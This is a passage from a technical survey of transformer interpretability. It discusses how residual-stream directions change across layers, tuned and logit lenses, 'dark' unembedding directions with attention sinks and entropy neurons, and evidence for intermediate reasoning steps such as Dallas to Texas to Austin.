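The layers are free to use any basis only if they all use the same one. Suppose the layers up to layer 10 use the rotation R, and the later ones use a different rotation S. Layer 20 then reads W_I Sᵀ R h from what the early layers wrote, instead of W_I h. To correct this, some layer in between would have to turn Rh into Sh by adding Sh − Rh. The layers do this extra work in nostalgebraist's thought experiment about a rotated GPT-2.

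Applying the same rotation throughout the model preserves all angles, including the angle between a direction at layer 5 and one at layer 20, or between either of them and a row of W_U. So although the individual coordinates are arbitrary, whether two layers represent something in the same direction does not depend on them. The logit lens also gives identical results on the original and rotated models, so its failures cannot come from the choice of coordinates.

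### Coordinates that stand out anyway

Trained models favour some coordinates. Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) later found the same effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 numbers. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch.

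The researchers also used a test that needs no threshold. If every piece of information lay along a random direction, the numbers in a vector would look like draws from a bell curve, and their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, would be 3. The actual kurtosis was far higher. When they applied a random rotation to the same vectors, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3.

The tails stayed as heavy or became heavier when the researchers replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike. LayerNorm had seemed the obvious cause because it subtracts a mean and scales each coordinate separately. To test whether rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic were the cause, the researchers rotated the whole trained model with random matrices. The test loss barely changed from about 3.02.

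They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every read from the stream and every write to it went through the same rotation. In the other, each read and each write had its own. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. In the coordinates that the layers compute in, the heavy tails reappeared with the shared rotation but were only faint with separate ones. A transformer evidently doesn't need special coordinates to work well. They seem to emerge when all the layers' weights use the same coordinates during training.

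The model with separate rotations does not prove that every layer can have its own basis, because each rotation is fixed and sits next to a learned matrix that can absorb it. Each direction in the stream must still have the same meaning in every layer, and only the coordinates of the layers' weights differ.

That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the most likely cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved it. Adam scales each weight's update by the past size of that weight's own gradient. On the first step, this moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. If the gradient is (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0). In coordinates rotated by 45°, the same gradient is about (3.5, 3.5), and the step is proportional to (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compares Adam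 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Rotating the parameters, training with SGD and then undoing the rotation gives the same model as training without the rotation, but the same procedure with Adam gives a different model. In a comment on the post, Caples wrote that SGD-trained models have no privileged basis simply because they are so unlikely to start in one. It is less clear why treating coordinates separately would lead Adam to align information with them, and Caples wrote only that it "somehow" does.

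*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) examined these large coordinates in a set of modern models and found that they generally work as a specialised module for predicting frequent tokens, which they promote or block through their interaction with the unembedding matrix. Deleting an outlier to improve the lens's output may therefore remove part of the model's prediction too.

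### The tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* provides the best-known evidence that layers differ in these ways. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 for a passage from the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need*. The researchers had even used an extended lens that retains the model's last layer:

W_U norm(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ))

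OPT 125M showed the same problem as BLOOM, with the current token as the lens's top choice in more than half the layers.

The lens was also biased. The researchers averaged its probability for each token over a large sample of text and compared the result with the same average for the final layer. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, which means that the lens underrates a typical token in the model's output by a factor of 16 to 32. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the same test (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits.

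Incomplete processing explains a wrong guess more easily than it explains this bias. A half-finished prediction could be vague about each position and still give every token the right average probability, just as a forecaster who knows little about tomorrow's weather can still predict rain on the right share of days. A large bias means that the later layers shift the lens output in a direction one could predict without seeing the text, so the outputs cannot be read as beliefs that the model updates as evidence comes in.

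The tuned lens puts a trained affine map in front of the logit lens:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ can supply a constant offset, and the matrix A_ℓ can shrink large coordinates and turn directions back. Training leaves the model itself fixed and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average over many positions of

Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q_ℓ(v))

where p(v) is the model's final probability for token v and q_ℓ(v) is the lens's. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next token, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts about text that the model does not know. Each map starts as the identity, which makes it an ordinary logit lens, and trains for 250 steps on about 260,000 tokens each.

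The result was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions were better in every model family the researchers tested. On Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the predictions improved smoothly with depth. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with a loss of at most 0.3 bits per byte on one dataset and no significant loss on another. Fine-tuning evidently leaves most of the directions that the lens uses unchanged.

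A trained map might pick up patterns that the model does not use, so the researchers found the directions that most affected the lens's output and erased them from the model's vectors. At layer 18 of the 24 layers of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. The reverse happened to a small extent, since erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

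These checks make it unlikely that the tuned lens's predictions come from irrelevant features. They don't show how much of its advantage comes from correcting an offset or rotated directions, rather than from computing what later layers would have computed. The Jacobian lens, a later method, avoids doing the later layers' computation itself by using a vector's average effect on the final layer instead of a map trained to match the model's prediction.

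### Turning directions or new content

The tuned lens researchers measured drift more directly in Pythia 12B. For every layer, they computed the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together over many tokens. They compared two matrices by treating each as one long vector and taking the cosine between them, which ignores overall scale. Layer 4 introduced two outlier coordinates so large that they dominated the comparison. With those removed, the covariances became gradually less similar as the number of layers between them increased. The covariance at the final layer often changed sharply.

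They also applied the map trained at one layer to the vectors of another and recorded how much the prediction error rose. Neighbouring layers could usually share a map with little increase in error. Across all pairs of layers, the increase had a rank correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity, so maps transferred worse between layers whose covariances differed more. Because of the outliers, the error rose more when a map trained on a layer with them was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case.

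Covariance can drift between layers without any directions turning. Suppose the vectors at one layer vary only along the first coordinate, and a later layer adds an equal amount of independent variation along the second. The cosine between the covariance matrices is 0.71, although everything in the first coordinate has stayed where it was. A map trained on the earlier layer may likewise transfer poorly to the later one only because it was never fitted to the new content. The Pythia measurements show that an affine map trained for one layer gradually becomes less suitable for others, but they don't separate the effect of old information moving from that of new information being added.

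### Running layers in the wrong order

If neighbouring layers used unrelated bases, swapping them should severely disrupt the model's predictions, because each layer would receive a vector in a basis that its weights don't fit. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) swapped each pair of adjacent layers in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and in separate runs deleted single layers, with no retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, and changes to the middle layers had the least effect.

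Swapping two layers in the middle of the network did less harm than removing one. A layer in the wrong place apparently still did something useful, which requires it to work with the vector it received and write its output in a form that other layers could use. The network's survival after a deletion is only weak evidence about the basis, since the missing layer may have contributed little.

The experiment is weaker evidence against slow turning. A layer run one place early reads the vector from one step before its usual input. If directions turn by 2° per layer, it still picks up 99.9% of a signal along any direction. Even at 29° per layer, the average turn that Oskin measured in small models, it would pick up 87%. Swapping therefore rules out sudden changes to unrelated bases in the middle layers, but not gradual turns that add up to a large angle over the whole network.

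Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic in every model and made the output highly uncertain. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, and as the only layer that moves the vector from the embedding's basis into the stream's. This fits the sudden jump that nostalgebraist saw after GPT-2's first layer, but the damage could equally come from missing content that all later layers rely on. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

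Lad and colleagues also compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA) and found blocks of consecutive layers with similar representations. CKA uses dot products to measure how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another within each layer, then compares those similarities between layers. Rotating all of a layer's vectors leaves the dot products unchanged, so two layers that differ only by a rotation would get a perfect score even though they hold the same information in different directions. The blocks are therefore evidence of similar content rather than a shared basis.

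### Phases of depth

Based on these and other results, Lad and colleagues hypothesized the four stages mentioned earlier: joining word fragments, building features, forming candidate tokens and suppressing what is irrelevant.

The second stage bears most on the basis. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the intermediate vectors, to decide whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined. At those layers the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions, so the vectors held information about meaning without yet strongly indicating particular tokens. The probe results are rather weak, with accuracies not far above 60% where guessing gives 50%, but the pattern appeared in several model families.

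For the third stage, they multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and looked for neurons that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens. These "prediction neurons" began to appear around the midpoint and became denser in later layers. Near the end, "suppression neurons", which strongly lower the scores of a few tokens, outnumbered them. The method measures direct effects, so it would miss an early neuron that promotes a token along a direction that only later aligns with the unembedding matrix. Prediction neurons may be absent from the first half because early layers do other work, or only because those layers do not write in the final basis.

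In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) used tuned lenses to look for phases in eight newer models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote each lens matrix A_ℓ as the identity plus a correction, and found the input directions in which the correction is strongest. They measured how similar these directions were from one layer to the next. In every model, similarity rose, stayed nearly level, and fell. On average, the rise took the first 20% of the layers, the plateau 59%, and the fall 21%. Deeper models had longer plateaus but about the same number of layers in the last phase.

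At the first layer, the tuned lens matched the model's final top token at roughly 20–33% of positions. By the middle phase, it matched at about 56%, compared with only 3–10% for the logit lens. The logit lens reached 30–50% only in the last phase. The layers in that phase also made contributions up to ten times as long as before, with most of the length coming from the MLPs.

Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the prediction is present from the earliest layers, but in directions the unembedding does not match. The first-layer result is only weak evidence for this. At that depth, a vector still consists largely of information about the current token, and a trained matrix can learn which tokens usually follow it. The "Barack" problem therefore applies fully here, and many of the early matches may be predictions that the lens itself made. The middle layers provide stronger evidence because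 the lens there matches the model at more than half of all positions, which takes far more context than the current token provides.

Their similarity measure also has limitations. A direction that already suits the unembedding needs no correction, so it may carry much of the prediction without being among the directions they tracked. Near the output, little is left to correct, so the correction matrix is nearly zero and its strongest directions may be close to arbitrary. This could explain part of the fall in similarity in the last phase. The long contributions and the sudden improvement of the logit lens do not depend on this measure, though, and they suggest that these models put the prediction into readable form mostly in the last fifth of the network.

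Throughout the network, each contribution was nearly perpendicular to the vector it was added to. This finding is ambiguous because the contribution could be adding new content in an unused direction or slightly rotating the existing vector. For example, rotating a vector by 3° without changing its length requires adding a vector at about 91.5° to the original. A change in length can help distinguish the two cases, as in Oskin's models.

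### One dictionary for all layers

Another approach is to test whether one set of directions can describe every layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and approximates each vector as a combination of a few of them. Researchers usually train one per layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a latent at layer 5 corresponds to one at layer 6. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single autoencoder on the vectors from all layers of a model. Its dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, and it could use 32 of them for each vector.

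With Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, this left 8–11% of the variance unexplained, which was comparable to the results of training a separate autoencoder for each layer. Newer models were harder to fit, with 21% unexplained for Gemma 2 2B and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B. Such a large dictionary has room for separate entries for each layer, so a good fit is not yet evidence that the layers share a basis. That depends on whether the same latents are active at different layers.

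Over ten million tokens, the activity of an average latent was spread widely over the layers, with a variance between 54% and 88% of the variance for all latents combined. For a single token, the variance was only 1–10% of what the same latent showed over many tokens. Lawson and colleagues had expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active, since the residual stream preserves what layers write. Instead, a latent was often active at just one layer for a given token, and at another layer for a different token.

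The first result suggests that many directions remain usable at many depths, as a shared basis would predict. The second has at least three possible explanations. Later layers may cancel the information soon after an earlier layer writes it. Its direction may rotate until a different latent describes it better. Or the information may stay unchanged but drop out of the list of 32, because the autoencoder keeps only the strongest latents and later contributions are larger, which leaves an old signal of constant size as a shrinking part of the vector. Lawson and colleagues name both drift and the growing size of the changes as obstacles.

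To test for drift, the researchers passed the vectors through pre-trained tuned lens maps before training the autoencoder on them. If drift had been the main reason latents stopped activating, bringing all layers closer to the final basis should have kept them active for longer. The spread for a single token increased, but the spread over many tokens fell to between 37% and 41%, and they judged the overall results much the same as before.

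That counts against the idea that turning explains most of the short-lived activity, but the test covers only part of the stream. A tuned lens is trained only to match the final prediction. If some information doesn't help with that match, perhaps because a later layer uses it in a nonlinear step, the loss doesn't train the map to correct its direction. Weight decay pulls the map towards the identity there, so any turning in those directions remains uncorrected.

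## Directions the output step barely reads

In the three-token example, Model A stored an intermediate result in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. Trained models have few or no such directions, but they have others in which even a fairly long vector changes the logits only slightly. Since 2024, researchers have identified some of what layers write in those directions.

### Ranking directions by their effect on the logits

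Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a product of three simpler ones. For the unembedding, this is

W_U = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions v_1, v_2, ..., v_d in the residual stream, each of length one, where d is the width of the stream. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of logits. S holds one number s_i for each pair, called a singular value, which is never negative. For a normalised vector h,

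W_U h = s_1 (v_1 · h) u_1 + ... + s_d (v_d · h) u_d

Moving h one unit along v_i therefore changes the logits by a vector of length s_i. If s_i is exactly zero, v_i lies in the null space of W_U, and moving h along it changes no logit.

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) sorted the directions of LLaMA 2 models by singular value and called the space spanned by the 5% with the smallest values "dark". The name refers to dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. In LLaMA 2 13B, the dark space has 256 of the stream's 5,120 dimensions.

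The logits still respond weakly to dark directions, so the length of a contribution matters. A contribution of length 100 along a direction with a singular value of 0.1 moves the logits as far as a contribution of length 1 along a direction with a singular value of 10. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from two models that each have 4,096 dimensions, 205 of them dark. At the final layer, the dark part of the vector had 58% of the whole vector's length in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 77% in Qwen3-8B, compared with about 22% for a vector with no preference among directions. The dark part's contribution to the logit vector had 25% of that vector's length in Llama and 11% in Qwen. These figures imply that a unit of length outside the dark space moves the logits roughly 3 times as far as a unit inside it in Llama, and 11 times as far in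 Qwen.

A fixed 5% also gives every model a dark space, whether or not any of its singular values are small. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) instead uses an approximate null space, which depends on how much of the total squared singular values the other directions account for. It includes a safeguard against finding such a space when the values are all nearly equal. The paper calls the exact null space brittle for learned matrices, presumably because a tiny change in the weights turns a zero singular value into a small nonzero one.

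### How much room there is

The principal component analysis by Elhage and colleagues suggested that most of the stream was free for other uses. They also analysed the embedding and unembedding vectors together and found some dimensions that both used and others that only one used.

LLaMA 2 13B's unembedding, by contrast, has one large singular value, and Cancedda found that its direction tracks token frequency. The remaining values form a long, flat tail that declines only at the very end, and the 7B and 70B models have a similar pattern. This suggests that the unembedding responds to nearly every direction, and that only a small part of the stream is dark in any useful sense. The two methods differ somewhat, since principal component analysis uses squared singular values, usually after subtracting an average. Squaring makes a decline look steeper, but it cannot make a flat tail look steep,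 so much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the models.

In the smallest GPT-2, the band of weakly read directions is even narrower, but the output step reads them much more weakly. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the unembedding matrix's singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755 of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions that barely affect the output. LayerNorm already removes one direction by subtracting the mean, so *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) counts 511 directions in the smallest Pythia model, whose stream has 512 dimensions.

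Training details affect the size of this space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two otherwise identical versions of Pythia 160M, one trained with dropout and one without. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, here in the residual stream. The unembedding's singular values were generally lower in the model trained with dropout, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. They suggest that dropout encourages redundant encoding, which makes some columns of the unembedding nearly dependent on others.

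A dark space with few dimensions limits the number of separate signals it can hold, but not their magnitude. Layers can also keep intermediate results in directions that the unembedding reads well, if a later layer cancels them, as in Model B. So the singular values do not limit how much of the stream can serve purposes other than the current prediction.

### A long vector at the first token

Cancedda's original idea was close to the argument for Model A. He thought a model might keep lasting information about the text in the dark space, where it would barely affect the next prediction. When he projected the weight matrices of LLaMA 2 models onto the singular directions, he found that some heads and MLPs could write largely into the dark space. One possible explanation was that these components were useless and training had moved their output to where it would do no harm.

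To find out, he deleted parts of vectors and measured the effect on the loss. He sorted the directions by singular value, divided them into twenty equal bands, and built filters that keep only some of the bands. The test text was 405 English web passages with about 13,000 tokens in total. When he filtered the output of one MLP at a time in LLaMA 2 13B, the MLPs in layers 0 and 3 mattered far more than any others. For the MLP in layer 3, the loss stayed high even when the filter kept the top 95% of the directions, and recovered only when the filter also kept the remaining 5%, the dark band.

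This MLP has its main effect at the first position, which always holds the beginning-of-text token. There it writes a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the dark space. The vector stays in the stream until the last few layers, where MLPs and attention heads erase it and replace it with the prediction for that position.

Cancedda connects the vector to attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head cannot switch off when no earlier token is relevant. Most of its attention then goes to a sink token, usually the first. He argues that since the head still copies something from the sink, what it copies should disturb the prediction as little as possible, so it helps if the vector there is dark.

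That last step is incomplete, because a head multiplies whatever it fetches by its value and output matrices, which can turn a dark vector into one that the unembedding reads, or a readable vector into almost nothing. The vector's length may matter more than whether it is dark. When one vector is very long, normalisation shrinks everything else at that position to almost nothing, so every head receives nearly the same input there and can easily learn a key that identifies it.

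Without the attention sink, the model's writing becomes incoherent. Cancedda gave LLaMA 2 13B a prompt about flights to see grizzly bears in Alaska and, after layer 3, removed the part of the residual stream that was dark for both the embedding and the unembedding. The model produced fragments such as "the S, the 15, the 16". When he removed a similar number of directions but kept the dark band of the unembedding, it wrote a coherent paragraph about bears. He suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens, which would explain the repetition.

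These deletions affected every position, so they could not show whether the dark space mattered anywhere except at the first token. Cancedda therefore swapped the filtered part of each vector with the corresponding part from another passage, at the same layer and position, instead of deleting it. The first token's vector cannot depend on the text that follows, so it is the same in every passage. The swap therefore left it intact and changed all the others. Including the dark band in the swap made no special difference. When he deleted directions at the first token only, the sharp dependence on the dark band returned. He concluded that the primary function of the dark space is to make attention sinks possible.

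He also tested filters that spared the dark band and removed the bands just above it. After layer 12, removing a quarter of all directions this way raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. So at that depth, the 256 directions that the unembedding reads least mattered more than the 1,280 directions it reads slightly better.

Models produce attention sinks in different ways. In LLaMA 2 7B, the MLP in layer 1 creates the sink vector, and in the 70B model, the MLPs in layers 2 and 8 build it in two steps. GPT-2 also builds a long first-token vector, but evidence from Baroni and colleagues suggests that most of its sinks do not depend on the vector's length. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600 in the early layers. In the version without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500, similar to other tokens, but the share of heads that give the first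 token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every embedding, which may give heads another way to distinguish the first token. LLaMA 2 has no position vector, so its sinks may depend more on the long first-token vector.

### Dark content at later positions

Cancedda found that some later tokens in LLaMA 2 13B also received a lot of attention from the tokens after them, which attention sinks at the first token do not obviously explain. From around layer 13, an unusually large share of these later tokens' vectors was dark, but the vectors were almost perpendicular to the first token's. He could not tell whether these tokens were additional sinks.

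The swap test also has a weakness here, because it measures only the average loss over ordinary text. Dark content specific to a passage has little effect on that average, but it could still matter for a minority of predictions, such as those that copy a name from several sentences back.

Kuleshova and colleagues tested predictions of that kind in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They left the first token unchanged in every intervention, so its role as a sink could not explain the results. For the copying test, they made 128 sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. Language models normally predict the repeated half almost perfectly, and because the tokens are random, they can only do this by using the first half. The researchers then replaced the dark part of each vector with the dark part from another sequence at the same position, and rescaled the result to the original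 vector's length, in four consecutive layers at a time. Copying accuracy in Qwen fell almost to zero for windows starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20, while Llama's accuracy fell less.

Any large enough disturbance might ruin copying, so the researchers looked for a control in each window. This was a band of directions from the middle of the singular value spectrum that, when swapped, raised the loss on Wikipedia text as much as the dark swap did, to within 0.01. Swapping that band left Qwen's copying largely intact. The result was less clear in Llama. In layers 24–27, the control raised the loss on the repeated half more than the dark swap did, although the dark swap still reduced copying accuracy more.

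The experiments also used ordinary questions. Each question in the NQ-Swap dataset comes with a passage that contains a deliberately wrong answer. For example, one passage names the actor who played Crocodile Dundee as Gyanendra of Nepal. The model counts as following the passage if it assigns the inserted answer a higher probability than the answer it gives without the passage, here Paul Hogan. ConflictQA works similarly. Three other datasets test recall without a passage, using yes/no questions such as "Is the city of Tokyo in Japan?"

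Here the researchers shuffled the dark parts in layers 20–23 among the positions of the same text. The control shuffled a middle band, again matched for damage on Wikipedia text. The table gives the share of examples in which each model preferred the target answer. The target is the inserted answer for the two datasets with passages and the true answer for the recall questions.

| | Qwen, unchanged | Qwen, control | Qwen, dark | Llama, unchanged | Llama, control | Llama, dark |
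|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities (recall) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports (recall) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrity (recall) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The Qwen results are strong because the two interventions harm different abilities. Shuffling the dark part makes the model ignore the passage but hardly affects its recall, while shuffling the middle band, the control, mainly harms recall. If following a passage were just a more delicate task, the control should also have harmed it more than recall. The control also needed 2,648 directions to do as much general damage as the 205 dark ones. In Llama, shuffling the dark part also made the model follow the passage less, but the effect was smaller.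 Neither intervention changed Llama's recall much, so the control's effect on recall is missing there.

Other windows of layers gave broadly similar results, though the control was not always so selective. In layers 16–19 of Qwen, the control lowered the NQ-Swap score to 0.61 and the Cities score to 0.63, while the dark shuffle gave 0.30 and 0.99. Shuffling even the 32 darkest directions in layers 20–23 of Qwen lowered the NQ-Swap score from 0.88 to 0.76, and shuffling the 128 darkest lowered it to 0.37.

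After the dark shuffle, the model evidently lost access to the passage and fell back on names that sounded plausible, which put names like Gyanendra of Nepal at a disadvantage. To check whether the score of 0.22 instead reflected a return to stored knowledge, Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a plausible name that appeared neither in the passage nor in the model's memory. The shuffle made this name and the remembered answer more likely by almost the same amount.

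Shuffling only removes information, so the researchers also lengthened the dark part and shortened the rest. Both models then followed the passage more often, and the reverse adjustment made them follow it less often. In Llama, the increase peaked at an adjustment of about 20% and then declined. The increase is probably the best evidence that the dark part does something specific, since damage alone would rarely make a model use a passage more.

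The study has important limits. Its datasets differ in more than where the answer comes from, since the recall questions are short and have yes/no answers, while the others come with a passage and have names as answers. Shuffling positions probably also does more harm in a long text, where a vector can end up far from its original place. The interventions cover two models of similar size, and the effect was much weaker in one. Kuleshova and colleagues don't know how the dark content has its effect, but suggest it may influence which tokens the attention heads attend to.

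Some correlational evidence comes from more models. The researchers used the dark share of a vector's length to detect answers that the source text doesn't support, assuming that the dark share is larger when a model relies on the text. For LLaMA 2 7B on one question-answering dataset, this gave an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using an equal number of middle or random directions instead gave 0.50 and 0.52, respectively.

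Kuleshova and colleagues present their findings as contrary to the view that the dark space mainly serves attention sinks. The conflict with Cancedda's study is weaker because the two studies measured different things. Cancedda measured average loss in LLaMA 2, and Kuleshova and colleagues also found that, in most windows, disturbing dark content away from the first token had little effect on ordinary text prediction. Both results can hold if sinks matter to almost every prediction and the other dark content matters mostly when the answer has to come from the text.

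### How unread content changes confidence

Even a direction with a singular value of exactly zero can affect the prediction, because the final normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector. In the three-token example, a component of 3 in the unread direction lowered the probability of "dog" from 70% to 61%. A component of 30 would lower it to 37%, close to an even split among the three tokens.

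The order of the tokens never changes, because the normalisation divides every logit by the same number. If the part of the vector that the unembedding reads has length r and the unread part has length n, the unread part divides all logits by an extra

√(1 + n²/r²)

Raising a language model's "temperature" to make its output more random does the same thing. LLaMA 2 13B erases its long sink vector before the end, perhaps partly because the vector would otherwise make the prediction at the first position almost uniform.

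Some neurons appear to control the model's confidence through this effect. The last MLP of GPT-2 contains neurons with large output weights that hardly favour any token over another. Weight decay would normally shrink such weights unless they were useful. These neurons are called entropy neurons because changing their activity mostly changes the entropy of the prediction, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Stolfo and colleagues found that in the smallest GPT-2, they write almost exclusively into the dozen or so directions that the unembedding barely reads.

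To test the mechanism, they set one neuron at a time to its average activity and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the final normalisation's scale fixed at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's effect through the sum. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect. In GPT-2, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, roughly 80% of the effect of such neurons went through the scale, compared with about 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Direct logit attribution also fixes the scale, so it would attribute very little effect to these neurons.

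One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model's prediction is right but preventing very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss. The neuron is also active when a text repeats itself. On a repeated sequence of 100 tokens, holding its activation at its earlier average lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron's activity on repeated text depends partly on the attention heads that find and copy that text.

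*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined this connection with copying. According to a summary by Kuleshova and colleagues, it found that a few entropy neurons in the final layer suppress copying from the context. Dark content in the middle layers seems to do the opposite. But a final-layer neuron writes after all the attention heads have finished, so it can change the model's confidence in a copied token but not what the heads fetched.

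Entropy neurons do not account for every change in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared them in models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The neurons were largely the same and had similar weights, so they could not explain why the two versions differed in confidence. These directions also have uses besides regulating confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied sparse autoencoder latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Some of these latents read mostly from the directions with the smallest singular values. Removing some of that group changed the entropy of the output, but others in the same space behaved differently.

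The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm allow a more direct test, because their final step divides by a constant instead of the vector's own length. If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, they should have no effect in these models. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three top entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after they removed LayerNorm. Setting these neurons to their average activity raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one. The effect was also weaker in a model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm, so the training explains some of the decline but not all of it.

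The altered models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. A drop would be expected if the model had lost a way to reduce its confidence, but Baroni and colleagues think this one is too large for the disabled neurons alone to explain. They suggest the other parts of the model may also work less well on inputs whose lengths are no longer the same.

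They also measured how much the normalisation can distort attribution. In the smallest GPT-2, they compared each attention head's direct logit attribution with the change in the logits when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and normalised again. The two differed by 49% of the average size of the change. Some of this difference comes from content the unembedding does read, since that content also adds to the vector's length. But for a head that writes into the dark space, the change in length may be most of its immediate effect on the prediction.

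## Intermediate results for later layers, and their removal

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. If it does both steps in one pass, some layer must write a vector that represents Texas and a later layer must use it, even though "Texas" is not the next word at any position in the sentence. Two-step questions are therefore a good place to look for contributions that, like layer 1's in Model A, decide the answer without any direct effect.

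### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers this question. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active on any token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then fixed the attention weights at their values from the real run and worked out how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the output. They call this diagram an attribution graph.

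In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for the word "capital" then activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped the Texas step.

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers also intervened on Claude itself by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual activity. When they did this to the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features that promote capitals in general hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found by asking the same question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

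The swap is the best evidence for a middle step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. The California features may promote "Sacramento" a little by themselves, but the researchers had grouped the features that mainly do this separately. A bigger limitation is that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

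Arithmetic matches Model A more closely. One feature in Claude is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It is also active in some academic citations. For example, it helps predict the year 1995 for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this feature, the direct effect on the output was weak, but the indirect effect through features for the sum changed the predicted year. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998.

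An intermediate result can also directly promote a wrong answer. Claude correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its features for "4 + 5" promote "9" as the output by default, and when the context requires another step, they also activate features that use the 9 to reach 27. Direct logit attribution would presumably show that the "4 + 5" features promote 9 over 27, although they are necessary for computing 27.

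### Texas at the city's position

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, repeated the Dallas test on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer Google model whose vectors anyone can inspect and edit. The model correctly answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities and 30 of 51 similar questions about capitals of countries.

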